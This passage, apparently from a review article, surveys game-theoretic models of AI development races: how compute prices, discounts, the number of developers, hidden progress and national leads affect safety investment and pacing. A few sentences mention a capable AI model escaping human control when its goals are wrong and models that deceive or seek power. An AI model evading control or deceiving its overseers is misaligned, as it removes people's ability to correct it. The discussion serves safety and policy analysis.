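In the model so far, both developers pay the same price for compute. In practice, cloud companies often give particular customers a discount, and Jensen and colleagues mention OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example. A government could similarly subsidize one developer's compute.

In this model, a large enough discount for a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, provided that developers lose something beyond the prize when a disaster happens (*d* > 0). Rivals become practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer no longer needs to worry about performance and can buy a great deal of safety for very little money. This gives some formal support to the idea that a leader with far more compute than its rivals could be careful without losing the race.

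Unless θ is low, the chance of a disaster first rises as one developer's price falls, for the same reason that a general price cut is harmful, and comes down only when the discount becomes extreme. A government that offered a moderate discount could therefore leave everyone worse off than if it had offered none.

The result also depends on the prize staying the same size however well the winner's system performs. Jensen and colleagues say in a footnote that it isn't strictly true if developers value better or earlier AI for its own sake. Real developers surely do to some extent, because customers pay more for better models, so even a company far ahead of its rivals would have a reason to use cheap chips to improve performance. Developers also can't enter or leave the race in the model, so it can't show whether a huge discount would drive rivals out or whether cheap compute would attract new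 ones.

The effect of a moderate discount on compute depends on which developer gets it. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute, and let one of them buy compute at half price.

If θ is high, giving the discount to the stronger developer is safer than giving it to the weaker one. The discount lengthens the stronger developer's lead, which relieves the pressure on it, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A discount for the weaker developer brings the two closer together, and both then cut corners. At moderately high values of θ, a discount for the stronger developer is the best option, but at the highest values examined, giving no discount is safer.

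If θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is safer. Both are willing to invest in safety, and the main danger is that the weaker one falls so far behind that it cuts corners to compete. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this danger by assuming that only the winner's AI can do harm. Under the same assumption, Jensen and colleagues find that favouring the stronger developer is better for any θ above −1. The case for long leads therefore depends partly on whether the developer in second place can cause a catastrophe, since a long lead may push it to cut corners.

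Giving cheap compute to the more cautious developer doesn't always help. Suppose the developers disagree about how hard safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If one of them thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to help the other, but if they disagree only somewhat, helping the more cautious one can make a disaster more likely. When any developer can cause a disaster, even a very large disagreement doesn't guarantee that helping the more cautious one is better.

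Caution can also mean believing that a disaster would be worse. Jensen and colleagues again find many cases in which the discount should go to the less cautious developer. That developer responds more strongly to competition, so it cuts safety a lot when it is behind and less when it has a comfortable lead. The more cautious developer gives up less safety even when it is behind.

All of these results come from a computer program that starts with a guess at each developer's choices, works out each one's best response to the other, and repeats this until the choices stop changing. Jensen and colleagues check each claim at a finite number of values of α, β, θ and the other quantities, concentrating on those they find most plausible, and they acknowledge that the claims are not strict mathematical results. The threshold for θ has a simple algebraic explanation, so it is less likely to fail at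 an untested value than the more complicated results about whom to subsidise.

### How the number of developers changes the answer

The effect of extra compute may depend on how many developers there are, so results for two identical developers may not hold for more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a company more likely to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but slows its arrival.

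If a fixed pool of resources is divided among more companies, more of it goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This fits the earlier models, in which adding rivals usually made everyone less careful.

Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance that AGI is catastrophic when it arrives reverses at a critical number of companies. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, says that more resources may improve safety when there are fewer companies, because they can put more into safety as well as capability. The reversal implies that more resources make catastrophe more likely when there are many companies.

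Below the same cutoff, companies expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but companies race anyway because one that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe that somebody else caused. Dziuda writes that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

This suggests why the effect of resources changes direction. A company that doesn't win now is still in the race, so its gain from winning now depends on the value of staying in. Extra resources for everyone make the race end sooner. If a company expects to benefit on average from the end of the race, an earlier end makes staying in more valuable and winning immediately less urgent. If it expects to be harmed, an earlier end brings that harm closer and makes winning first more urgent.

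For illustration, suppose that AGI will arrive in ten years, or in five with extra compute, and that $1.10 a year from now is worth the same as $1 today. In a race with few companies, winning now is worth $20 billion to a company, and staying in the race is worth an average of $10 billion when AGI arrives. That $10 billion is worth $3.9 billion today if the wait is ten years and $6.2 billion if it is five. Extra compute therefore reduces the advantage of winning now over staying in the race from $16.1 billion to $13.8 billion.

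In a crowded race, winning now is worth −$2 billion, because the company has cut safety so much that its own AGI would probably be a disaster. Staying in the race is worth −$10 billion when AGI arrives. Discounted to today, that is −$3.9 billion if AGI is ten years away and −$6.2 billion if it is five years away. The shorter wait raises the advantage of winning now from $1.9 billion to $4.2 billion, so the company has more reason to choose speed over safety.

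*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar situation, the "suicide region", in which companies invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. Making a catastrophe worse widens the range of conditions in which they race. This result depends on the assumption that whoever comes second is doomed anyway, which makes a slim chance of surviving as the winner the better option. In Jensen and colleagues' model, where a disaster hurts winners and losers equally, a developer that fears disaster more will sacrifice less safety to compete.

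Cheaper compute can change the number of developers as well as what each can afford. In the earlier example with an entry cost, halving the price of compute made room for six developers instead of four. If the critical number were five, extra compute would improve safety with four developers but reduce it with six. Limits on compute would be similarly unreliable. Dziuda suggests that governments limit the number of developers and support the rest so they can afford both safety and new capability. Applying this advice directly would require knowing the critical number for real AI developers.

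### Evidence on the tradeoff

The threshold α/β depends on how much compute helps safety work. Many experiments have found that performance improves with compute according to a power law like the one Jensen and colleagues use. They say that researchers have studied the scaling of safety far less. If safety work depends mostly on people, α is small and cheap compute is more likely to be harmful. With β at 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1 if α is 0.5, but only 0.2 if α is 0.1.

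Gan's model of the final stage of AI development is even less favourable to safety compute. At the starting share, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that developers give to safety, regardless of how many chips they have. If every developer's compute doubled and the shares stayed the same, capability would advance faster but safety learning would not, so developers would reach each new level of capability with less safety knowledge. Gan finds that making every developer raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. However, Gan assumes the returns to safety compute rather than estimating them from data.

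Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ either. They think a significant tradeoff is probably more likely, which would favour expensive compute, but they cite an experiment as an example of the opposite case. In that experiment, published in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as the models grew. This is mildly encouraging about α, since it suggests that some kinds of safety training benefit from scale about as much as performance does. It provides much less evidence about θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes when performance rises and safety work stays the same. The experiment also varied model size, which only roughly tracks compute.

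A better test would be to train AI models of increasing capability with the same amount of safety work and count how often each one fails. Even this test would measure ordinary failures, such as harmful answers, while the theoretical models concern disasters that nobody has observed. Capability could easily affect the two differently. A more capable AI model may follow instructions more reliably in everyday use, which makes θ look low or negative, but also be better at escaping control if its goals are wrong. Gan assumes that danger rises with capability because of this second effect.

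The value of θ may also vary with what a developer does. Jensen and colleagues distinguish between improving a system and letting it do more. A carmaker can improve its self-driving software through research, or it can allow the same software to drive on city streets as well as highways. The researchers expect the second choice to make safety more costly. If the same holds for AI developers, one that uses cheap chips to make a chatbot more accurate may face a mild tradeoff, while one that uses them to run thousands of agents with access to other people's computers may face a steep one.

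## Models in which developers can slow down and respond to each other

In the models described so far, developers choose once and can't change their choice. Real developers can watch each other, slow down, and speed up again if their rivals don't follow. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

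Three models from 2026 show when developers might hold back anyway. None of them includes a price for compute, so in this section "abundant compute" means that every developer can move faster, and "racing" refers to how fast developers move.

### Danger that depends on how far capability is ahead of safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can each move at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (their maximum). Safety improves at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the developers do. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the level that safety work has reached. Above that level, disaster occurs at some rate per unit of time, called the hazard, which may rise as the frontier gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Pausing above the safe level doesn't remove the danger, because the dangerous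 systems still exist, but it gives safety time to catch up.

Each unit of capability raises a developer's profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Both developers discount future profit at a rate *r*, and development costs nothing.

Suppose both start exactly at the safe level. If they pace together at speed *g*, their profits grow at a rate of *g*(α − β) and they face no danger. The whole stream of profit is then worth

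1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

times a year's current profit. If they race together at full speed and the hazard is a constant λ₀, it is worth

1/(*r* + λ₀ − (α − β))

The hazard works like an extra discount rate, since a developer may not survive to collect later profits. Comparing the two expressions shows that pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ₀ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The left side is the danger that the developers avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up.

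The two developers may not pace even when both would be better off doing so. Fudenberg and Koh find a second cutoff, above which racing is no longer an equilibrium.

| Hazard | What the developers can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Race |
| Between the two cutoffs | Race or pace |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pace |

The cutoffs differ because a developer loses less when both slow down than when it slows down alone. When both slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but avoids the harm from its rival's growth. A leader that slows down alone gives up the same growth while its rival keeps growing. Between the cutoffs, a developer will slow down only if it expects the other to do the same, much as in the Stag Hunt.

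Even a very small loss in profits can stop a developer from slowing down first. In one of the paper's examples, a developer with a slight lead faces a rival that never slows down. If the leader slows down until the rival catches up and then races, its profits are worth 0.3396 on the paper's scale. Racing immediately gives it 0.3448, so it races, even though both developers would do better if they both slowed down.

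When the hazard is between the cutoffs, developers can keep each other pacing without a contract, because if either stops pacing, both race from then on. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, provided the hazard never goes above the upper cutoff, this threat works exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together.

The outcome also depends on how far safety lags behind the frontier at the start. If the gap is already large, the leader never stops racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to disaster.

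### What a higher top speed does to pacing

Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1, so the extension that follows is not in their paper. Suppose extra compute raises the top speed to *v* but doesn't help safety. Pacing is worth the same as before, while racing is now worth 1/(*r* + λ₀ − *v*(α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing only when

λ₀ ≥ (*v* − *g*)(α − β)

The bar is higher, so it takes a greater danger to make pacing pay.

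For example, let α be 0.3, β 0.2 and *g* 0.5, with a discount rate of 20 percent a year. At a top speed of 1, the two developers prefer pacing together to racing together if the hazard is at least 5 percent a year. If compute doubles and speed rises with its square root, as Gan assumes, the top speed becomes 1.41 and the threshold rises to 9.1 percent. At a hazard of 7 percent, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit, while racing is worth 5.9 years before compute doubles and 7.8 years afterward. The extra compute therefore changes the developers' preference from pacing to racing.

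This calculation compares only two fixed courses of action, so it doesn't give the paper's full equilibrium cutoff. In the full model, developers can change speed at any moment, and racing can survive well above the bar. The upper cutoff probably moves in the same direction, though. If we measure time in units that make the new top speed equal to 1, the paper's formula puts this cutoff at (*v* − *g*)α, and in the example it rises from 15 to 27 percent.

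Compute could also speed up safety work. To leave the bar where it was, the speed of safety work, *g*, would have to rise by as much as *v* does, from 0.5 to 0.91. That is an 83 percent increase, compared with 41 percent for capability. Even then, developers might still race, because Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to the top speed.

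If the hazard rises with the gap, the effect of more compute depends on how much it raises developers' top speed. A small increase can make racing less attractive because developers get into serious danger sooner. A large enough increase still makes racing worthwhile because profits grow so fast that developers would accept the greater danger.

### Progress that rivals can't see

The models discussed so far assume that each developer immediately sees the other's progress. In practice, developers use their best AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between building an AI model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see it.

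A developer can cheat by racing in secret during the lag. By the time its rival finds out, it leads by the length of the lag times 1 − *g*. The rival can then race too, but can't recover the lost ground. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is below some maximum. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag.

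The maximum lag is very sensitive to speed. With the numbers above and a hazard of 7 percent, the paper's formula gives a maximum of about 17 months. If the top speed rises by 10 percent, which takes 21 percent more compute under the square-root rule, the maximum falls to under 7 months. At the new speed, pacing together is still worth more than racing together, but cheating is more profitable than before because a developer can get further ahead before anyone notices.

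Developers that want to slow down therefore have a reason to let outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the companies, and give the example of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. If compute keeps making development faster, these evaluators will have to report more quickly to stay as useful.

### Danger that comes from development itself

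Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* instead assumes that disaster strikes when the frontier crosses an unknown threshold. Using an existing system is safe, so a developer that stops can keep earning from what it has built. Stopping is permanent, and the danger ends once both developers have stopped.

Suppose two developers are level with each other. If one continues a little further, its profit permanently rises by some percentage, but it also runs some risk of losing everything. It should continue while the proportional gain in profit is greater than the added risk, and stop when the two are equal. It calculates the gain as if its rival will not advance.

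If developers can see each other stop, they never go beyond this point. A developer that stops there knows its rival will see that it has stopped and then have no reason to continue either. They may stop a little earlier, but never before the point where a developer with no serious rival would stop.

In one of the paper's examples, rivalry raises the cumulative chance of disaster from 22 percent to 78 percent. Each unit of capability raises the value of a developer's market at a rate of 0.3. The hazard per unit of capability starts at 0.2 and rises from there. If the developers always split the market equally, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If the more capable developer gets a bigger share, pulling ahead is worth another 0.5, and they don't stop until the hazard reaches 0.8.

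Extra compute would not change the capability at which developers stop in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The model has developers advance at a fixed speed, but suppose that extra compute doubled it. A month of development would then add twice as much to future profit and carry twice the risk. Because both double, the developers would stop at the same capability but reach it in half the time, with the same chance of disaster on the way.

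That last result depends on the hazard being a fixed function of capability. If developers learn to make systems safer over time, reaching each level of capability sooner means knowing less about safety when they get there, so the hazard is higher. Speed mattered in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* for the same reason, since safety in that model improves at its own rate.

The paper also covers the case where some danger remains after everyone stops. A developer then compares the gain in profit with the growth of the hazard rather than its size. Speed cancels out here too, but a technology that is more dangerous at every level can make developers go further, because a developer that already expects to lose everything has less to protect.

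### When developers are slow to notice that a rival has stopped

Speed matters if developers take time to notice that a rival has stopped. A developer that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and remains exposed to the danger the rival creates. Each would rather the other stopped first, so both continue past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information.

Fudenberg and Koh show that when news travels quickly enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. The faster development is, the further a developer advances during that delay. If a developer takes three months on average to notice and advances by one unit of capability a year, it goes a quarter of a unit further in that time, or half a unit at twice the speed. In this model, abundant compute adds to racing because faster development makes the overshoot larger.

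If news reaches developers too slowly, it can be an equilibrium for both to race until disaster strikes. In the paper's main numerical example, this happens when the average delay is longer than 15 periods. Doubling the speed of development doesn't change that threshold, because it scales the gains and the dangers equally.

Fudenberg and Koh also model developers' doubt that their rival will ever stop, by adding a chance that the rival is a "crazy" type that never does. When trust is low, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, developers may either stop together or race forever. When trust is high, two developers who are both willing to stop are unlikely to race forever.

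More transparency can make things worse here. If a developer will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops. In the paper's example, faster news initially removes the equilibrium in which both stop together, and a developer becomes willing to stop first only once news travels about four times as fast. This harm occurs only when trust is low, with each developer thinking there is roughly a 7 to 12 percent chance that the other is rational.

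### The reward for arriving first

Gan's November 2026 model quantifies the prize. It covers what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the programming side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Each developer chooses a share of its compute to devote to capability research and keeps that share fixed for the whole period, so it anticipates its rivals' choices but can't react to them.

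A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every developer keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning against a rival by about 1 + κ, so κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early.

Whether a developer slows down depends on how much danger a month of delay removes. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, *H*, the hazard added up over the whole period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*⁻ᴴ, so an *H* of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance. *V* is the fall in *H* when all *N* developers take one month longer.

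If only one developer speeds up by a month, it adds *V*/*N* to the cumulative hazard. In return it gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*. Its chance of winning also rises by κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by what the developer expects to receive, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional gain of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + *NB*). The developer stops speeding up when the danger balances the two gains:

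*V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan calls the right side the racing hurdle. A developer accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least as large as the hurdle. If a common rule sets the same research share for everyone, no developer loses the prize by slowing down and the rule reflects all of the danger, so the hurdle is just *r*.

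The main scenario has three developers, *r* is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and the prize is worth three times *B*, which makes π one half. A month's head start raises a developer's chance of winning from 33 to 35 percent. The racing hurdle is 0.75 percent for discounting and shared danger plus 7.5 percent for the prize, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, so racing developers reject many months of delay that they would all accept together.

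| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In these figures, the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds its own danger instead, the chance of catastrophe still rises with every developer added, up to five, the most Gan considers.

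A single developer can't achieve much by slowing down. If one of the three adopts the common rule's share on its own, its rivals cut their shares only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Audits alone wouldn't slow the race either, so Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026 to have no effect on speed.

If the prize no longer depended on speed, three developers would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. Measured this way, the prize accounts for 91 percent of the difference between racing and a common rule. If developers are first made to count all the danger they create, the prize accounts for only 39 percent. The prize and the failure to count all the danger make each other's effects worse, so there is no single correct way to divide the difference between them.

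Publishing research would remove both causes. Gan finds that if every developer released all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. This requires far more openness than letting evaluators check how advanced a rival is. In practice, developers publish late and leave a lot out, and foreign rivals can also use what they publish.

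### Where compute enters

The racing hurdle contains the number of developers, the discount rate, the prize and the reward for arriving early, but not compute. Compute affects the result only through *V*, because it determines how many months a developer saves by doing more research. In Gan's scenario the saving is small. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22.1 months, partly because compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer does more of its research when it has more chips.

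Gan's equations imply that three racing developers would be no safer if they all started with more compute, though he doesn't report this case. The arrival date and the danger depend on how much compute goes to capability research, which is the research share times the total. If the total doubles, the developers can halve their share to 25 percent without changing the date or the danger, and they do so because the hurdle hasn't moved. The takeoff period still lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is still 75 percent.

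With four or five developers, by contrast, doubling compute shortens the takeoff period from 14.6 months to about 11.5. These developers already use 95 percent of their compute for capability research, the maximum in the model because 5 percent is reserved for safety, and they would go faster if they had more. With three developers, fear of catastrophe limits the pace first, so more compute speeds up the race only when a shortage of chips is the limit.

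This gives some support to the view that the prize matters more than compute, but it depends heavily on the model leaving out revenue from customers during the takeoff period. Developers in the model therefore lose no revenue when they move chips from customers to research, whereas a real developer would. With more chips, a real developer could serve its customers and still do more research, so it would probably speed up.

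Gan's appendix varies how fast compute grows, but it can't show whether abundant compute reduces racing. For each growth rate, he chooses a new κ so that developers again put 50 percent of their compute into research, so the results don't show how developers would respond to the change in compute. He reports only how much of the gap between racing and coordination the prize explains. That figure is 89 percent when compute doubles every 20 months, against 91 percent in the main scenario, where it doubles every six.

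A rough numerical solution with κ and everything else held fixed suggests that developers respond mostly by putting a smaller share of their compute into capability research. If compute doubles every four months, three racing developers put in about 27 percent. The takeoff period still lasts about 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls slightly, to around 72 percent.

Gan's appendix also includes cases with shorter takeoff periods and κ held fixed. If takeoff at full speed would take 12 months instead of 18, developers raise their research share to 95 percent. However, Gan also adjusts the danger so that the shorter period still carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Each month is therefore more dangerous, and developers can avoid some of that danger by hurrying through. Extra compute alone wouldn't have this effect, so the result doesn't show that faster progress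 by itself leads to more racing.

None of these numbers is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes the size of the prize. He also chooses κ, without estimating it from data, so that three developers put 50 percent of their compute into research. The model therefore can't explain why they race at that speed. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. The model comes from a single working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed. Gan says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and that he checked the output himself.

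### Holding back while compute grows

In three companion papers, Gan uses related models to study restraint. One of them includes customers again, though it has a single developer under a regulator and no race. Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Slowing research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips no longer needed for research. If customers can use those chips at once, it is better to take the safety compute from customers. If they can't, some of it should come from capability research as well.

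Growing compute makes it easier for a developer to wait and catch up later. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan shows that a developer that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path month for month with one eighth of its compute instead of half, because its compute has quadrupled in the meantime. The developer can spend the first year on safety research and then use the spare compute for more of it. If compute doubled only every 20 months, the developer would need about a third of its compute to repeat the path and would have much less to spare.

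In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even if safety research is less productive than Gan assumes in the main scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. The plan assumes that no rival overtakes the developer while it waits. It accounts for rivals only by requiring that each level of capability arrive no more than a year late.

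Growth in compute makes an agreement to pause harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause when one is ahead of the other. The country that is behind advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as the gap closes, so the leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead would suggest. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so each month reduces the time a country would need to reach the frozen frontier if it secretly broke the agreement. This leaves the other country less time to detect the violation and respond.

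Cooperation lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each country gains from the agreement. In one of Gan's examples, this condition holds until month 18.9. A pause that begins with adequate inspections can therefore fail later, even if neither country's intentions change, because inspectors no longer have enough time to catch cheating.

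## Who gets the extra compute, and what happens when it is stored up

Cheaper compute benefits rich developers as well as poor ones. In most models of AI racing, a leader can take more safety precautions when it is far ahead, so extra compute could reduce safety if it brings competitors closer together. It also matters when developers use the compute, because they can stockpile chips during a pause and use them when it ends.

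### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of falling costs for training AI models. Costs fall because each dollar buys more arithmetic operations and because better algorithms need fewer operations.

The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of capability. Training a model to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

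The performance effect is that every developer, including the largest, can reach a higher level of capability on the same budget. The largest developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, and may have a monopoly on each one for a while. Smaller developers can eventually afford to match those capabilities, but by then the largest have usually moved further ahead.

This weakens the claim that cheap compute brings many new competitors into the race. Cheap compute lets more developers reach any given level of capability, but many of them may never reach the frontier. Some will specialise instead. Pilz and colleagues mention smaller models that beat GPT-4 in niches such as finance but fall well short of it on general tests.

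In their basic analysis, Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's budget stays the same and that all developers benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms. They note in a longer version from 2023 that the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, about 20 times as much as GPT-3. Large developers can also widen the gap by keeping their best algorithms secret. But if a leader publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), others can use it without paying to train their own.

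### When the gap shrinks, holds or grows

Suppose a rich developer has 100 units of compute and a poor one has 10, and both amounts double. The effect on the gap in capability depends on how capability rises with compute.

| How capability rises with compute | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds one point | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| In proportion to the square root of compute | 6.8 points | 9.7 points |
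| Towards a ceiling of 100 points | 41 points | 29 points |

In the first row, both developers gain one point, so the gap stays the same. In the second, the gap widens because the rich developer goes from 10 points to 14.1, while the poor one goes from 3.2 to 4.5. In the third, a developer with *C* units of compute gets 100*C*/(*C* + 10) points. The gap narrows because the rich developer rises only from 91 to 95, while the poor one rises from 50 to 67.

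A ceiling helps the developer with less compute only once the one with more gets near it. If the two had started with 1 unit and 0.1 units, doubling both would have widened the gap from 8 points to 15.

As performance nears a ceiling, a smaller gap between developers also doesn't have to mean more racing, because being ahead can be worth less. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a slightly better one is now worth almost nothing. The exceptions are markets where a product earns money by beating a rival's. In automated trading, as Pilz and colleagues note, a tiny speed advantage can bring in a lot of money. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage if they find it hard to switch.

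### Measuring the lead in time

To judge how long a leader can wait, it is more useful to measure how long the developer with less compute needs to reach the current level of the one with more. The gap between them in points on a scale doesn't show this.

If everyone's compute doubles every six months, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, to reach the leader's current position. This is true of all three rows in the table, because in each the same amount of compute gives either developer the same capability.

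Doubling both developers' compute once leaves the lead at 20 months. But if compute starts doubling every three months, the lead falls to 10 months, even though the rich developer still has ten times as much. Faster growth in compute therefore shortens time leads.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz define the critical period as the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to many smaller developers. For example, a leader that finds its model can break into computer systems can use this period to warn governments and help fix security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Fast growth in compute shortens this period.

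Better algorithms shorten real leads further. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* discusses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese competitors. The institute calculates that this alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten gives a higher figure, equating a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, or roughly four to seven months per doubling.

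### Using a lead to buy time for safety

Some people think a leader should get more compute than its rivals so that it can slow down. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) makes this argument about the United States and China. Interpretability is research into what happens inside AI models, and Amodei hopes it will eventually work like a medical scan that reveals whether a model is deceptive or seeks power. He wanted US export controls on chips to create a "security buffer". With a lead of one or two years, American developers could use part of that time for interpretability before building the most powerful systems, and still finish first. If both countries reached those systems at the same time, he thought, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown practically impossible.

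Amodei had already defended export controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to matching American models at lower cost. *2028* (2026), published by his company, Anthropic, also argues for them, saying that tighter controls and action against copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that a neck-and-neck race would put more pressure on companies to release models without proper safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

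One ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, uses a similar idea. The US government moves most of the trailing American developers' compute to the leading developer, which uses its lead to make its AI safer.

All of these proposals depend on unequal access to compute. They give no reason to think that more chips for everyone would make developers slow down, and Amodei's version implies the opposite if the extra chips help those behind catch up.

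How much of its lead a country loses by slowing down depends on how compute turns into capability. Suppose American developers give up half their compute and Chinese developers change nothing. If capability follows the amount of compute a developer has, the American compute advantage falls from 16 times to eight, and the lead implied by compute falls from 13 months to about ten and then stays there. ChinaTalk uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the United States could give up a large share of its compute and lose less of its lead than people expect.

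If capability instead accumulates through research, the lead keeps shrinking for as long as the restriction lasts. For example, a leader might be seven months ahead of a rival that progresses as fast as the leader did before the restriction. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, a leader with half its compute progresses at 71 percent of its former speed and loses its lead in about two years. If it stops completely, the lead lasts seven months. In both cases, the leader can delay the frontier by seven months in total before its rival overtakes it.

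### Whether the lead is long enough

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk adds two months because American developers often keep their best models in-house for months before release. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the gap at six and a half months.

These figures are about half of what one would expect from the difference in compute. The Institute for Progress attributes most of the shortfall to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese developers also adopt American research ideas, and they buy training data for less a few months after American developers do. Extra chips therefore give the leader a smaller lead than the compute ratio alone would produce, because some of its discoveries also help its pursuers.

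For the same reason, slowing down sets the leader back less than it seems to. If American developers held back each new model for another six months, the models available for Chinese developers to copy would be six months older. ChinaTalk concludes that the balance between them might hardly change. However, delaying release isn't pacing, because it gives developers more time for testing but doesn't slow the growth of capability inside the company.

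A lead of seven to nine months is well short of the one to two years that Amodei had in mind, and by his estimates even two years might not have been enough. In 2025 he expected interpretability to become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If a developer had delayed such a system from 2027 to 2029, interpretability would still have been at least a year from ready. But Amodei also said partial progress would help, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models reliably by 2027.

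Nobody seems to have decided how long a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, people in Washington who wanted a longer lead before slowing down had no clear answer when Qian asked how long it should be. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet many Americans still describe China as catching up. If they judge the lead by how threatened they feel, no amount of extra compute is sure to satisfy them.

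Even if the United States has a long lead over China, an American developer that slows down alone can lose customers to other American developers long before a Chinese one catches up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) therefore proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on limits together, and acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

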